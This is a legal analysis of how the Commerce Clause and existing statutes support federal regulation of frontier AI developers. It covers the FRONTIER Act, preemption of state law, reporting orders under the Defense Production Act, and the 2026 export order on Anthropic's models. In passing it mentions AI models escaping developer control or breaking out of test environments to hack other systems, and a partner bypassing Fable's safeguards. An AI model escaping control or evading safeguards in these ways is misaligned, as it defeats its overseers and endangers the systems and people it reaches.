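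As federal contractors, many of the companies could claim immunity from some state laws, but they lost that immunity when they became licensees, according to *The Role of the States*, an article from the early years of the 1954 act. Private ownership also made the companies responsible for accidents. They soon told Congress that they could not succeed on their own, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1978), and in 1957 Congress limited their liability. The Supreme Court upheld the limit in 1978, treating it as ordinary economic regulation.

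### Plutonium and AI models

People who want stricter control of AI often cite nuclear energy. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he favored creating an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. Later that month he and two colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. That agency inspects civilian nuclear sites under agreements with governments. Congress could create a domestic licensing system by statute, as it did for reactors, but binding international inspections would probably need a treaty or another agreement approved by Congress.

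The commerce findings would be fairly easy to adapt to AI. Congress could find that a dangerous model might cause damage in other states, for instance by helping someone attack hospital computers. Congress would need evidence for this finding, and courts would probably accept it more readily for a company with paying customers than for a hobbyist.

The property power would be much less useful. The Atomic Energy Commission could attach conditions to nuclear fuel because it owned the fuel. Private companies built most advanced AI models with their own money and equipment, so the government has no comparable supply to sell or withhold. It can set terms in its contracts with developers, but a company can decline the contract. It could also try to take ownership of the models, as it did with fissionable material in 1946, but it would have to compensate the companies, whereas plutonium then had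 few private owners to compensate.

Fissionable material is also physical and scarce. An inspector can weigh it, and a company that gives it away no longer has it. The weights of an AI model, the numbers that training produces and that determine its behavior, are information, and someone can copy them without removing the original. The advanced chips used for training, whose export the government already restricts, are a closer parallel to uranium. The weights are more like the secret information that the 1946 act protected, and a law against publishing them could raise free speech objections whichever power Congress used to pass it.

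This physical difference makes enforcement harder but has little effect on the commerce power. Congress could regulate Filburn's wheat, which was not scarce either. The commerce power also does not depend on the government having owned the regulated goods.

A war power argument would be harder to make. The laws in *Hamilton* and *Woods* dealt with conditions that a declared war had caused or worsened, while most proposals for AI regulation aim to prevent a future danger. Congress also has peacetime defense powers, which it has used in laws such as the Defense Production Act to direct private industry. But if a possible military use let Congress regulate every part of a company's business, the same argument would cover chemicals, shipping and most of engineering. Jackson's warning is especially relevant here, because fear of a powerful new technology can produce the same haste that he associated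 with war.

A treaty would add less than its supporters may expect. Under *Holland*, it could let Congress regulate AI work that the commerce power does not cover, but that power already covers companies selling models across the country. Under *Raich*, Congress could probably regulate some noncommercial training too. A treaty might matter more for an isolated researcher who shares nothing, though after *Bond*, Congress would have to say clearly that it meant to cover such a person.

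An AI treaty would probably also need a statute to give an American regulator its authority. President Wilson proclaimed the bird treaty in December 1916, and Congress passed the law to enforce it nearly nineteen months later.

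## The FRONTIER Act, a commerce-based bill for AI developers

On July 23, 2026, three Republicans and three Democrats in the House introduced a bill to regulate the companies that train the most capable AI models. Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts led the group, as Obernolte's office announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would let the Commerce Department set safety rules for these companies and, in an emergency, order them to stop training or using a model. Its drafters tied its wording closely to the commerce power, which should help the bill survive a constitutional challenge but may also leave out some of the models they most wanted to cover.

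### Commerce in the definitions

The bill's long title describes federal oversight of frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce", and its main definitions use similar wording. A foundation model is a general-purpose model "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained or started training a frontier model. To deploy a model means to make it available to someone else in such commerce. Spending counts toward the bill's size thresholds only if it is "paid or incurred" in interstate or foreign commerce.

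These are jurisdictional elements. The government would have to prove both that the company operates in interstate commerce and that someone has made the model available or used it there. The Corporate Transparency Act's reporting provisions had no such language, which Judge Burke found mystifying.

The statement of constitutional authority that Obernolte attached is much less careful. Its full text is "Article I, Section 8", which contains eighteen clauses. The Congressional Record's *Constitutional Authority Statement* (2026) prints 58 such statements for that day, and about half of them cite the section as a whole. Eleven cite the Commerce Clause by number, including one that Trahan attached to a different bill. The vagueness should not matter in court, since the Supreme Court held in the 1948 rent control case that a law's validity does not depend on Congress naming the power it uses.

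The bill also has no findings. Justice Clark's opinion in *McClung* did not require them, but under *Lopez* they can help when the effect on commerce is not obvious. A rival Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, opens with a declaration that AI poses risks to national security, public safety, economic competitiveness and "healthy labor and other markets", among other things. The House sponsors could easily add more specific findings, for example on the cost of a cyberattack on hospitals or banks in several states.

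### Who would have to do what

A single chip that completes 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 7,900 years to perform 10^26 operations. A company with 32,000 of these chips could finish in three months.

Every developer above that threshold has duties, and richer ones have more. The revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months and include a company's affiliates.

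| Developer | Additional threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report when releasing a new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register and pay a fee; report on the risks of using its own models internally, normally every three months |
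| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Retain a licensed private organization to assess its safety measures, with a report at least every six months |

The duties concern "catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that arises in certain ways, such as the model giving someone help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Critical safety incidents include the theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model. A developer would owe up to $1 million a day for most violations.

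The registration rule is milder than a licensing system. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, but the bill gives officials no power to refuse a properly completed one. Privately held developers would have to name everyone who owns 5 percent or more, a much lower threshold than the Corporate Transparency Act's 25 percent. The bill's licenses are for the private organizations that would assess the largest developers and judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

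A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules. This official could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but could not lower them. That limit is odd because the bill also requires the official to consider advances in algorithms and hardware, which may let a company build a dangerous model with less computing power. To cover a model trained with half the threshold number of operations, the official would need Congress to amend the statute, which it surely has the power to do.

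### Orders to stop a model

The strongest power in the bill, in Section 8, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that is "present or impending". The power applies to frontier developers of every size.

The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent to wait. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. If the developer waited until the tenth day and the Secretary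 took all 30, only five days would remain to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed.

A final order requires a written finding with reasons and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times but must make a new finding on current facts each time. Violating either kind of order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could be punished by up to ten years in prison.

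Courts would have a limited role. A developer could challenge a final order only in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., which could set it aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. No court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on a claim that section 8, or the Secretary's authority under the act, violates the Constitution. A developer could therefore argue immediately that Congress lacks power over its internal use of a model, but would have to wait for a final order to argue that the model was safe. It is less clear whether the exception covers a developer who accepts that section 8 is generally valid and objects only to its use in one case.

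The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not rely on another statute for that purpose unless it expressly mentioned section 8, so the bill would take some authority away from the executive branch as well as grant it.

### "In commerce" and "affecting commerce"

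Congress has two common ways of writing a jurisdictional element, and courts read them differently. In 2001 the Supreme Court explained that "affecting commerce" shows Congress wants to use its full power, whereas "in commerce" usually covers less. Title II of the 1964 act uses the broader wording for hotels and restaurants whose operations "affect commerce", but the FRONTIER Act uses only the narrower wording.

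The difference between "in commerce" and "affecting commerce" decided *FTC v. Bunte Brothers* (1941). An Illinois candy maker sold packages with an element of chance, which the Federal Trade Commission considered an unfair practice. The sales in question were all within Illinois, but the agency argued that they hurt competitors in other states who had to obey the Commission's rules. The Court ruled for the candy maker because the statute covered unfair methods of competition "in commerce". It did not doubt that Congress could give the Commission more authority, and Congress did so in 1975 by changing the words to "in or affecting commerce".

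The same problem has come up in internet cases. In *United States v. MacEwan* (2006), which concerned a Pennsylvania man who had downloaded illegal images, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit called the internet both a channel and an instrumentality of interstate commerce. It held that prosecutors did not need to show that the files had crossed a state line. A year later the Tenth Circuit read similar statutory words more strictly and threw out a conviction because prosecutors had not shown this. Congress then amended the law to cover images that move "in or affecting" commerce.

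So a court could hold that Congress has the power to regulate an AI developer and still rule against the Secretary, because the bill does not use all of that power. How likely this is depends on what the developer does with its model.

### Selling access across the country

Suppose a company in California sells access to its model to customers in every state. Each request and answer travels over telecommunications networks, which the Congressional Research Service counts among the channels of commerce. The servers and cables are instrumentalities of commerce, at least in the Third Circuit's view. Selling access is economic activity, and a court would hardly need the substantial effects test. If the company also has customers abroad, Congress can use its power over foreign commerce.

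The jurisdictional elements are equally easy to prove, because the company operates in interstate commerce and makes its model available there. Even a judge who took the narrowest view of "in commerce" would probably agree.

The bill's purpose of preventing mass death, rather than improving the software market, does not weaken its basis in the Commerce Clause. In *Darby*, the Court refused to examine Congress's motive, and Title II was about dignity as well as trade.

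The drafters may have overlooked models that are still in training. While the company is training its next model, nobody has made it available to anyone or used it. On a literal reading, it is not yet a "foundation model", so it cannot be a "frontier model" either. The Act still covers the company because of the model it already sells, but section 8 allows orders against the development "of a frontier model". The company could argue that the Secretary has no authority to stop a training run until the model is in use.

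Courts would probably reject this argument. The bill mentions the "development" of frontier models many times, and covers a developer that has "initiated the training" of one. Those words would mean little if a model had to be in use first. The Constitution poses no serious obstacle either. Under *NFIB*, Congress may not regulate inactive people on the theory that they will enter a market later, but a company running thousands of chips to build a product is already active. Still, the sponsors could remove the doubt by covering models that a developer intends to make available or use in commerce.

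### Keeping a model inside the company

Suppose a drug company in Ohio trains a frontier model in its own data center in the state. Only its scientists in Ohio use the model, over a private network, and the company doesn't sell access to it.

The bill's provisions on internal use are clearly meant for models like this. Large developers have to report the catastrophic risks of using their own models, outside assessors have to examine those risks, and the Secretary can suspend internal use in an emergency. But a model meets the bill's definition of a foundation model only if someone makes it available or uses it "in interstate or foreign commerce". The company has not made this model available to anyone outside, so the definition covers it only if the company's internal use counts as use in such commerce.

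The Supreme Court interpreted the word "used" in *Jones v. United States* (2000), a case about a man who threw a firebomb into his cousin's house in Indiana. The federal arson law covers property "used in" interstate commerce or in any activity affecting it. Prosecutors argued that the house qualified because its mortgage, insurance policy and natural gas came from outside Indiana. The Court disagreed, holding that "used" implies that the owner actively employs the property for commercial purposes.

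The drug company's model would meet that test more easily than the house did. The company's scientists use it every day to design drugs that the company sells across the country. But the arson law also covers property used in an activity that merely affects commerce, and the FRONTIER Act does not. The company could therefore argue that it uses the model in research, and that only the drugs enter interstate commerce.

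The government could reply that the provisions on internal use would be nearly useless on that reading. This argument is good but not conclusive, since those provisions would still apply when a company internally uses a model that it also sells. A judge considering *Butts* might hesitate to stretch the definition, particularly in a case with a possible prison sentence.

The Constitution itself gives the government more latitude. The channels of commerce give it little support, at least while the model stays on a private network. The chips and much of the training data may have come from other states, but that resembles the out-of-state meat at Ollie's Barbecue, which connected the restaurant to interstate commerce without showing that discrimination harmed that commerce.

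Congress's power over the instrumentalities of interstate commerce offers a better argument, because Congress may protect them even from entirely local threats. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of another AI bill, has complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". A model that did this from Ohio would attack computers in other states over the internet. If the Secretary's order rests on the risk of a cyberattack, Congress's power to protect the network should support it. The argument is weaker if the danger is that an employee could use the model to make a pathogen in the company's own laboratory.

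The substantial effects test covers both dangers. A company that builds a model for use in its business does not buy one from somebody else, much as Roscoe Filburn grew wheat to feed his animals instead of buying it. The sums are also much larger than Filburn's, and a single company buying tens of thousands of chips may affect the market on its own. The government could also cite *Raich*, which allows Congress to regulate local activity when leaving it out would undercut a wider scheme. If the law covered only released models, a developer could avoid it by keeping its most dangerous model for itself.

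Congress therefore probably has the power to regulate the drug company's model, but this bill is less certain to give the Secretary that authority. Adding two words to the definition would largely solve the problem. If it covered models used "in or affecting" interstate or foreign commerce, a phrase the Federal Trade Commission's statute now uses, the government could rely on all the arguments above.

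### Giving the weights away

A third developer is a nonprofit that trains a frontier model with donated money and posts the weights online for anyone to copy. It charges nothing and has no customers.

Whether a developer makes a profit makes little difference. The bill applies to any "entity", and the Supreme Court saw no reason to exclude nonprofits from the Commerce Clause in a 1997 case about a summer camp in Maine. The clause also doesn't require a sale, as Filburn's case showed.

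Posting the weights uses a channel of commerce, since people in other states can download them. The bill's definition of deployment fits this well because it includes making a model available for "modification, copying, or combination with other software", which is what people do with published weights. A free model also competes with paid ones, so a court can see the economic effect of its release without much inference. The nonprofit very likely operates in interstate commerce too, because it has to buy or rent a great deal of computing power.

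The nonprofit might have few duties under the bill. To count as a large frontier developer, an organization must have both $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue, and the bill does not specify whether donations count as revenue. If they do not, a charity could spend billions on AI and still have to file only release and incident reports. This gap comes from the bill's thresholds, not from a limit on the commerce power.

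An emergency order might also come too late. It would bind the nonprofit, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted in concert with them, but usually not a stranger who had already downloaded the weights. The Secretary would therefore have a strong reason to act before the release. An order against publishing could raise free speech objections, which are separate from the question of Congress's power.

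### How judges might divide

The case for broad federal power is straightforward under current precedent. *Raich* treats the production, distribution and consumption of commodities as economic activity, and a model is a costly product that businesses make and use. Justice Breyer's dissent in *Morrison* would go further and let Congress regulate a dangerous model because of the damage it might do to trade in other states, even if training it were not economic activity. The majority rejected that approach for violent crime, but the government does not need it to regulate companies.

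Justice Thomas limits commerce to trade and transport, excluding manufacturing, so he would draw the line elsewhere. If he treated training a model like manufacturing, Congress could regulate the California company's sales but probably not its training runs. The drug company would be outside the commerce power altogether. The nonprofit's free download would be a harder case, since it involves transport but no sale.

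Thomas wrote only for himself, and his approach would upset much existing law, including federal rules for factories and power plants. The bill is more likely to run into trouble with a judge who accepts the current tests but applies them skeptically, as Judge Burke did to the Corporate Transparency Act. Such a judge might object that section 8 is really about public safety, which belongs to the states' police power. But Congress may pursue safety by regulating business, as it does with drugs, aircraft and reactors.

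The bill's computing threshold also supports the government's commerce argument. A developer using 10^26 operations is very unlikely to be as local as the isolated lunchroom Hugo Black worried about in 1964. The argument would weaken if Congress lowered the threshold enough to cover students and hobbyists.

### State laws and *Murphy v. NCAA*

Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing how they handle catastrophic risks, outside audits of those risks, and incident reports. States could keep general laws that do not target AI developers, laws on how people use AI, laws protecting minors, and rules for their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB-315 as the statutes Section 9 targets.

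*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) limits how Congress can do this. A 1992 federal law forbade most states to authorize sports betting. In 2014, New Jersey repealed its bans on sports betting at casinos and racetracks. The NCAA and the major professional leagues sued, and lower courts held that the repeal was an unlawful authorization. The Supreme Court ruled for New Jersey. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that Congress can regulate sports betting directly but cannot tell a state legislature which laws it may pass.

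Defenders of the 1992 law had called it ordinary preemption. Alito answered that preemption has to work through rules for private parties. The provision at issue neither gave anyone a federal right to run a betting business nor prohibited anyone from running one, so it regulated only the states.

Section 9 should satisfy *Murphy*, although its wording, which begins by declaring what "no State" may do, resembles the wording that failed in that case. The Court accepts similar wording in the 1978 airline law because that law gives airlines a right. Section 9 likewise gives developers a right to be free of certain state duties, and the rest of the bill imposes federal duties on many of the same companies. The bill also gives no orders to state officials. State attorneys general may receive incident reports and sue developers for penalties, but they don't have to do either.

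*Murphy* also requires a preemption clause to rest on one of Congress's own powers, and the bill is drafted more loosely on this point. For section 9 alone, it defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns a model "for internal use or for use by a third party". The definition sets no minimum size and does not mention commerce. On its face, the clause would protect even a tiny developer from state law, though the bill imposes no duties on that developer.

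The definition of catastrophic risk may partly prevent this. The provisions on disclosure and outside audits concern catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as risks from a frontier developer's frontier model. If a court applies that definition, these provisions displace state rules only for companies and models that already have the required link to commerce, and a state could still make smaller developers disclose how they manage their risks. The provision on incident reports, however, covers safety and security incidents involving "an AI model" of any size, and it refers to "catastrophic harm", which the bill does not define. A state might therefore be unable to require incident reports from a small developer that has no federal duty to make them. This provision has a weaker textual link to the commerce power, though Congress could probably justify it as a rule for a national market,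 as it did for airlines.

The word "new" also creates doubt. It might mean duties that a state adds after the bill becomes law, which would leave California's statute alone, or duties beyond those in the federal act. Trahan's office evidently intends to displace the existing statutes, and the bill's ban on states "enforcing" such laws supports the second reading. But courts do not always follow a sponsor's summary, and the sponsors could avoid a lawsuit by naming the laws or deleting "new."

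*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, calls it "a bold bet" to displace named state laws when the federal version might not survive review. If a court strikes down the federal duties but keeps section 9, developers would have neither set of rules to follow. The bill has no clause on what happens to the rest if one part is struck down. In *Murphy*, the Court threw out the whole 1992 law, including a part that restricted private people, because it thought Congress would not have wanted that part without the rest. A court might well reason the same way about section 9, but Congress could remove the doubt by providing that state laws revive if the federal duties are struck down.

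### Ceilings, floors and the Senate draft

Most of the political argument has been about how much state law to displace. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan had a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The preemption would have covered laws unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption made it "net-negative as written".

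The FRONTIER Act displaces fewer kinds of state law, but its preemption has no end date. It also dropped the draft's protections for whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the new bill would let an employee report an incident to the Under Secretary but would not protect them from being fired for doing so.

Other groups want a federal minimum that states can exceed. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organizations asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits, and asked that Congress leave states free to add stricter rules. On November 19, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy of Utah and Don Beyer of Virginia released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which takes this approach. Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling". According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,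 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models".

A federal minimum needs the same constitutional basis as a preemptive law, since Congress is regulating developers either way. A minimum is safer, though, because California's duties would still be in force if a court struck down the SAFE AI Act's. But developers might have to follow several sets of rules, which is the usual reason for preferring a single national law.

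In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating their own bill. In September, it was close enough to finished that senators might introduce it within a week, according to Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters account of the terms. Developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

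The Commerce Clause most easily supports a power to block releases, because releasing a model to the public puts it into interstate trade, or at least onto the internet. The government would not have to prove that a company's private use of the model was "in commerce". But that power alone would not address harm that a model causes before its release. The FRONTIER Act also covers development and internal use, which makes it more useful against that danger but gives developers more grounds to challenge it in court.

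Anthropic, one of the companies that any of these bills would regulate, has also circulated a draft, and Politico published a leaked copy in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. A federal statute can have that effect if it replaces broad existing authority with narrower authority. The FRONTIER Act carries some of the same risk because it makes section 8 the exclusive means of stopping a model.

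None of these proposals is law. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, the same day as the SAFE AI Act outline, and promised the full text later. The new text will show whether the sponsors have kept "in interstate or foreign commerce" as the test for a model that never leaves the company.

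## Reporting orders and export controls on AI models, 2023–2026

Congress had passed no law on frontier developers by early December 2026, but two presidents had used older security laws to regulate them. Joe Biden's administration told companies to report large training runs. Donald Trump's administration made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for more than two weeks. Few people doubted that Congress could give the executive branch these powers. The main argument in both cases was over whether existing statutes had done so, which was much less clear.

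### Reports on large training runs

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president steer private industry toward military needs. Its best-known provision lets the government require a factory to fill government orders before those of other customers. Section 705 (50 U.S.C. § 4555) lets the president demand reports needed to administer the act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

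Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, directed the Commerce Department to use its authority under the act to collect information on AI, as Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) explains. A company had to report if it was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, the figure the FRONTIER Act's sponsors later chose. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to describe the training, say who held the model's weights and how the weights were protected, and report the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

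After a pilot survey, the department published a proposed rule in September 2024. The rule would have required quarterly reports and answers to the department's follow-up questions, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The department proposed to put these duties in its existing "Industrial Base Surveys" regulations (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024, title page).

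Republican senators and technology trade groups objected that Biden was turning a law about military supply into a law about AI safety, with no shortage or emergency to justify it. Section 705 does not require an emergency, so their objection about purpose was the stronger one. A survey of the country's steelmaking capacity is plainly a study of industry. It is less obvious that such a study can cover a company's tests of whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, or that it can continue every quarter with no end date. The department answered that the armed forces would come to depend on these models and needed to know whether they were safe and reliable. That is a reasonable argument for asking about the models the military might buy, but a weaker one for asking about every model above a threshold.

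The courts never had to choose, because Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The department had not yet finished its rule.

Even a finished rule would have given the government only information, and the maximum penalty under section 705 is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. If a developer had reported that its new model could help someone design a weapon, the department could not have used section 705 to stop the release. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) looked for other laws that agencies might use without new legislation and found that some would need new regulations first.

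### The letter of June 12, 2026

The Trump administration began by removing controls on AI. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind a Biden-era rule that had added some models' weights to the list of items needing an export license. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that expressly disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

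Ten days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, and Fable 5, a version for the public that Anthropic had blocked from cybersecurity tasks. Lutnick told the company that "until further notice" it needed a license to export either model to any country or to transfer it to a foreign person anywhere. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

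Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which governs the export of civilian technology with military uses. The act has a secure constitutional basis in Congress's power over foreign commerce, so this national security authority was also an exercise of the commerce power. It was available in June 2026 because Congress had already passed the statute.

It is much less certain whether the statute covered this order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, is a regulation on military intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The letter did not specify which military intelligence use the models would serve, and its license requirement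 applied to foreigners from every country, including those with no tie to military intelligence.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell one company privately that it now needs a license. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular buyers in China, but the breadth of the June letter was unprecedented.

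Four House members questioned the order's legal basis in a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). One of them, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act the next month. The members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before it controls an emerging technology, and if not, what allowed it to skip it. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, and whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before the order arrived.

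The two sides answered that last question differently. David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior official on AI, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. He said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the technique had uncovered only a few minor software flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Lutnick's letter did not mention this dispute, which an agency with a settled procedure would have had to resolve on a record.

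### How a rule about foreigners reached Americans

The order did not stop American citizens from using Fable. The difficulty came from the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as exporting it to that person's country. The rule applies to a French student in Ohio, for example, but not to citizens or permanent residents.

Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities. Leaving the models on would have risked a violation each time a foreign customer logged in, so Anthropic turned both off for everyone within hours. By its own account, it was recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company presumably needed to fix the flaw.

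The June 2026 order resembles the Ollie's Barbecue case, where the link to interstate commerce was the restaurant's meat but the harm concerned its customers. The order's legal link was foreign access, but its largest effect was on people who were not foreign. However, Congress ‌chose the link for restaurants in the Civil Rights Act itself, after months of debate about whom the law should cover, whereas it never decided that export law should control what Americans may do with a chatbot.

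The domestic effect also depended on how Anthropic signed up its customers. A company that checked passports could have obeyed the same letter and kept serving Americans. If developers start checking passports, an export order will no longer work as a general recall.

### Is using a model an export?

When someone abroad uses Fable, the model's weights stay on a server in the United States. Export law deals mainly with possession, but as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* puts it, "What crosses borders is access to capability rather than possession of technology."

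Harvard Law Review describes a problem with applying export controls to foreigners inside the country. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and in 2016 the Commerce Department explained that potential access to a technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. A person who uses Fable sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, design or code.

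The department's best reply concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. The argument is that if enough answers can reproduce much of the model, selling answers amounts to releasing it. Harvard Law Review responds with a good comparison to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can, with difficulty, work backward from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed export rule excludes finished programs. Distillation may be a reason to limit bulk queries or cut off particular laboratories, but it hardly explains a ban on ordinary uses, such as a tourist asking for a recipe.

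Rozenshtein considers another theory, in which the models' answers are the controlled item. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer that explained how to build such software might therefore be an export. This theory would justify controlling dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not keep those answers from foreigners. In his letter, Lutnick named the two models but no category of answers.

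The department also had difficulty applying export controls to users abroad, because officials had not traditionally applied them to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote access, and Rozenshtein infers that members thought existing law did not cover it. The vote is useful evidence but not decisive, because legislatures sometimes pass laws to remove doubt about existing law, and the views of one house in 2026 are a poor guide to what Congress meant in 2018.

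Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible". Harvard Law Review, with the text available, found its legal backing "novel and uncertain", which seems more accurate. An order covering only the model's weights would have had a firm legal basis, but it would have affected almost nobody outside the company.

### How the order ended

Anthropic complied and negotiated. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again, in a letter quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The exemption covered a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had assessed the risk that the model would be diverted to others, and that Anthropic had promised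 to work with the government on standards and future releases. On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

According to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, the department reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments". It set no criteria for reimposing them and gave no rule that other developers could follow.

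Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its product on Fable, sued in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The company argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from controls under a separate emergency powers law. The department lifted the order a week after Legion sued, which removed the immediate need for an injunction.

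Legion's kind of case is hard to win. People usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside a decision that is arbitrary or poorly explained, but Congress exempted export controls from that act. A challenger can still argue that an agency acted wholly outside its powers, though in 2025 the Supreme Court called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass".

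Constitutional claims are more promising. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes a 1990s case in which an academic named Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules at the time required a license, and a federal trial judge agreed with Bernstein that software can be protected speech. The government lost, but the case never reached the Supreme Court, so the question remains unsettled. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, so the case may help a researcher more than a company selling access to a model.

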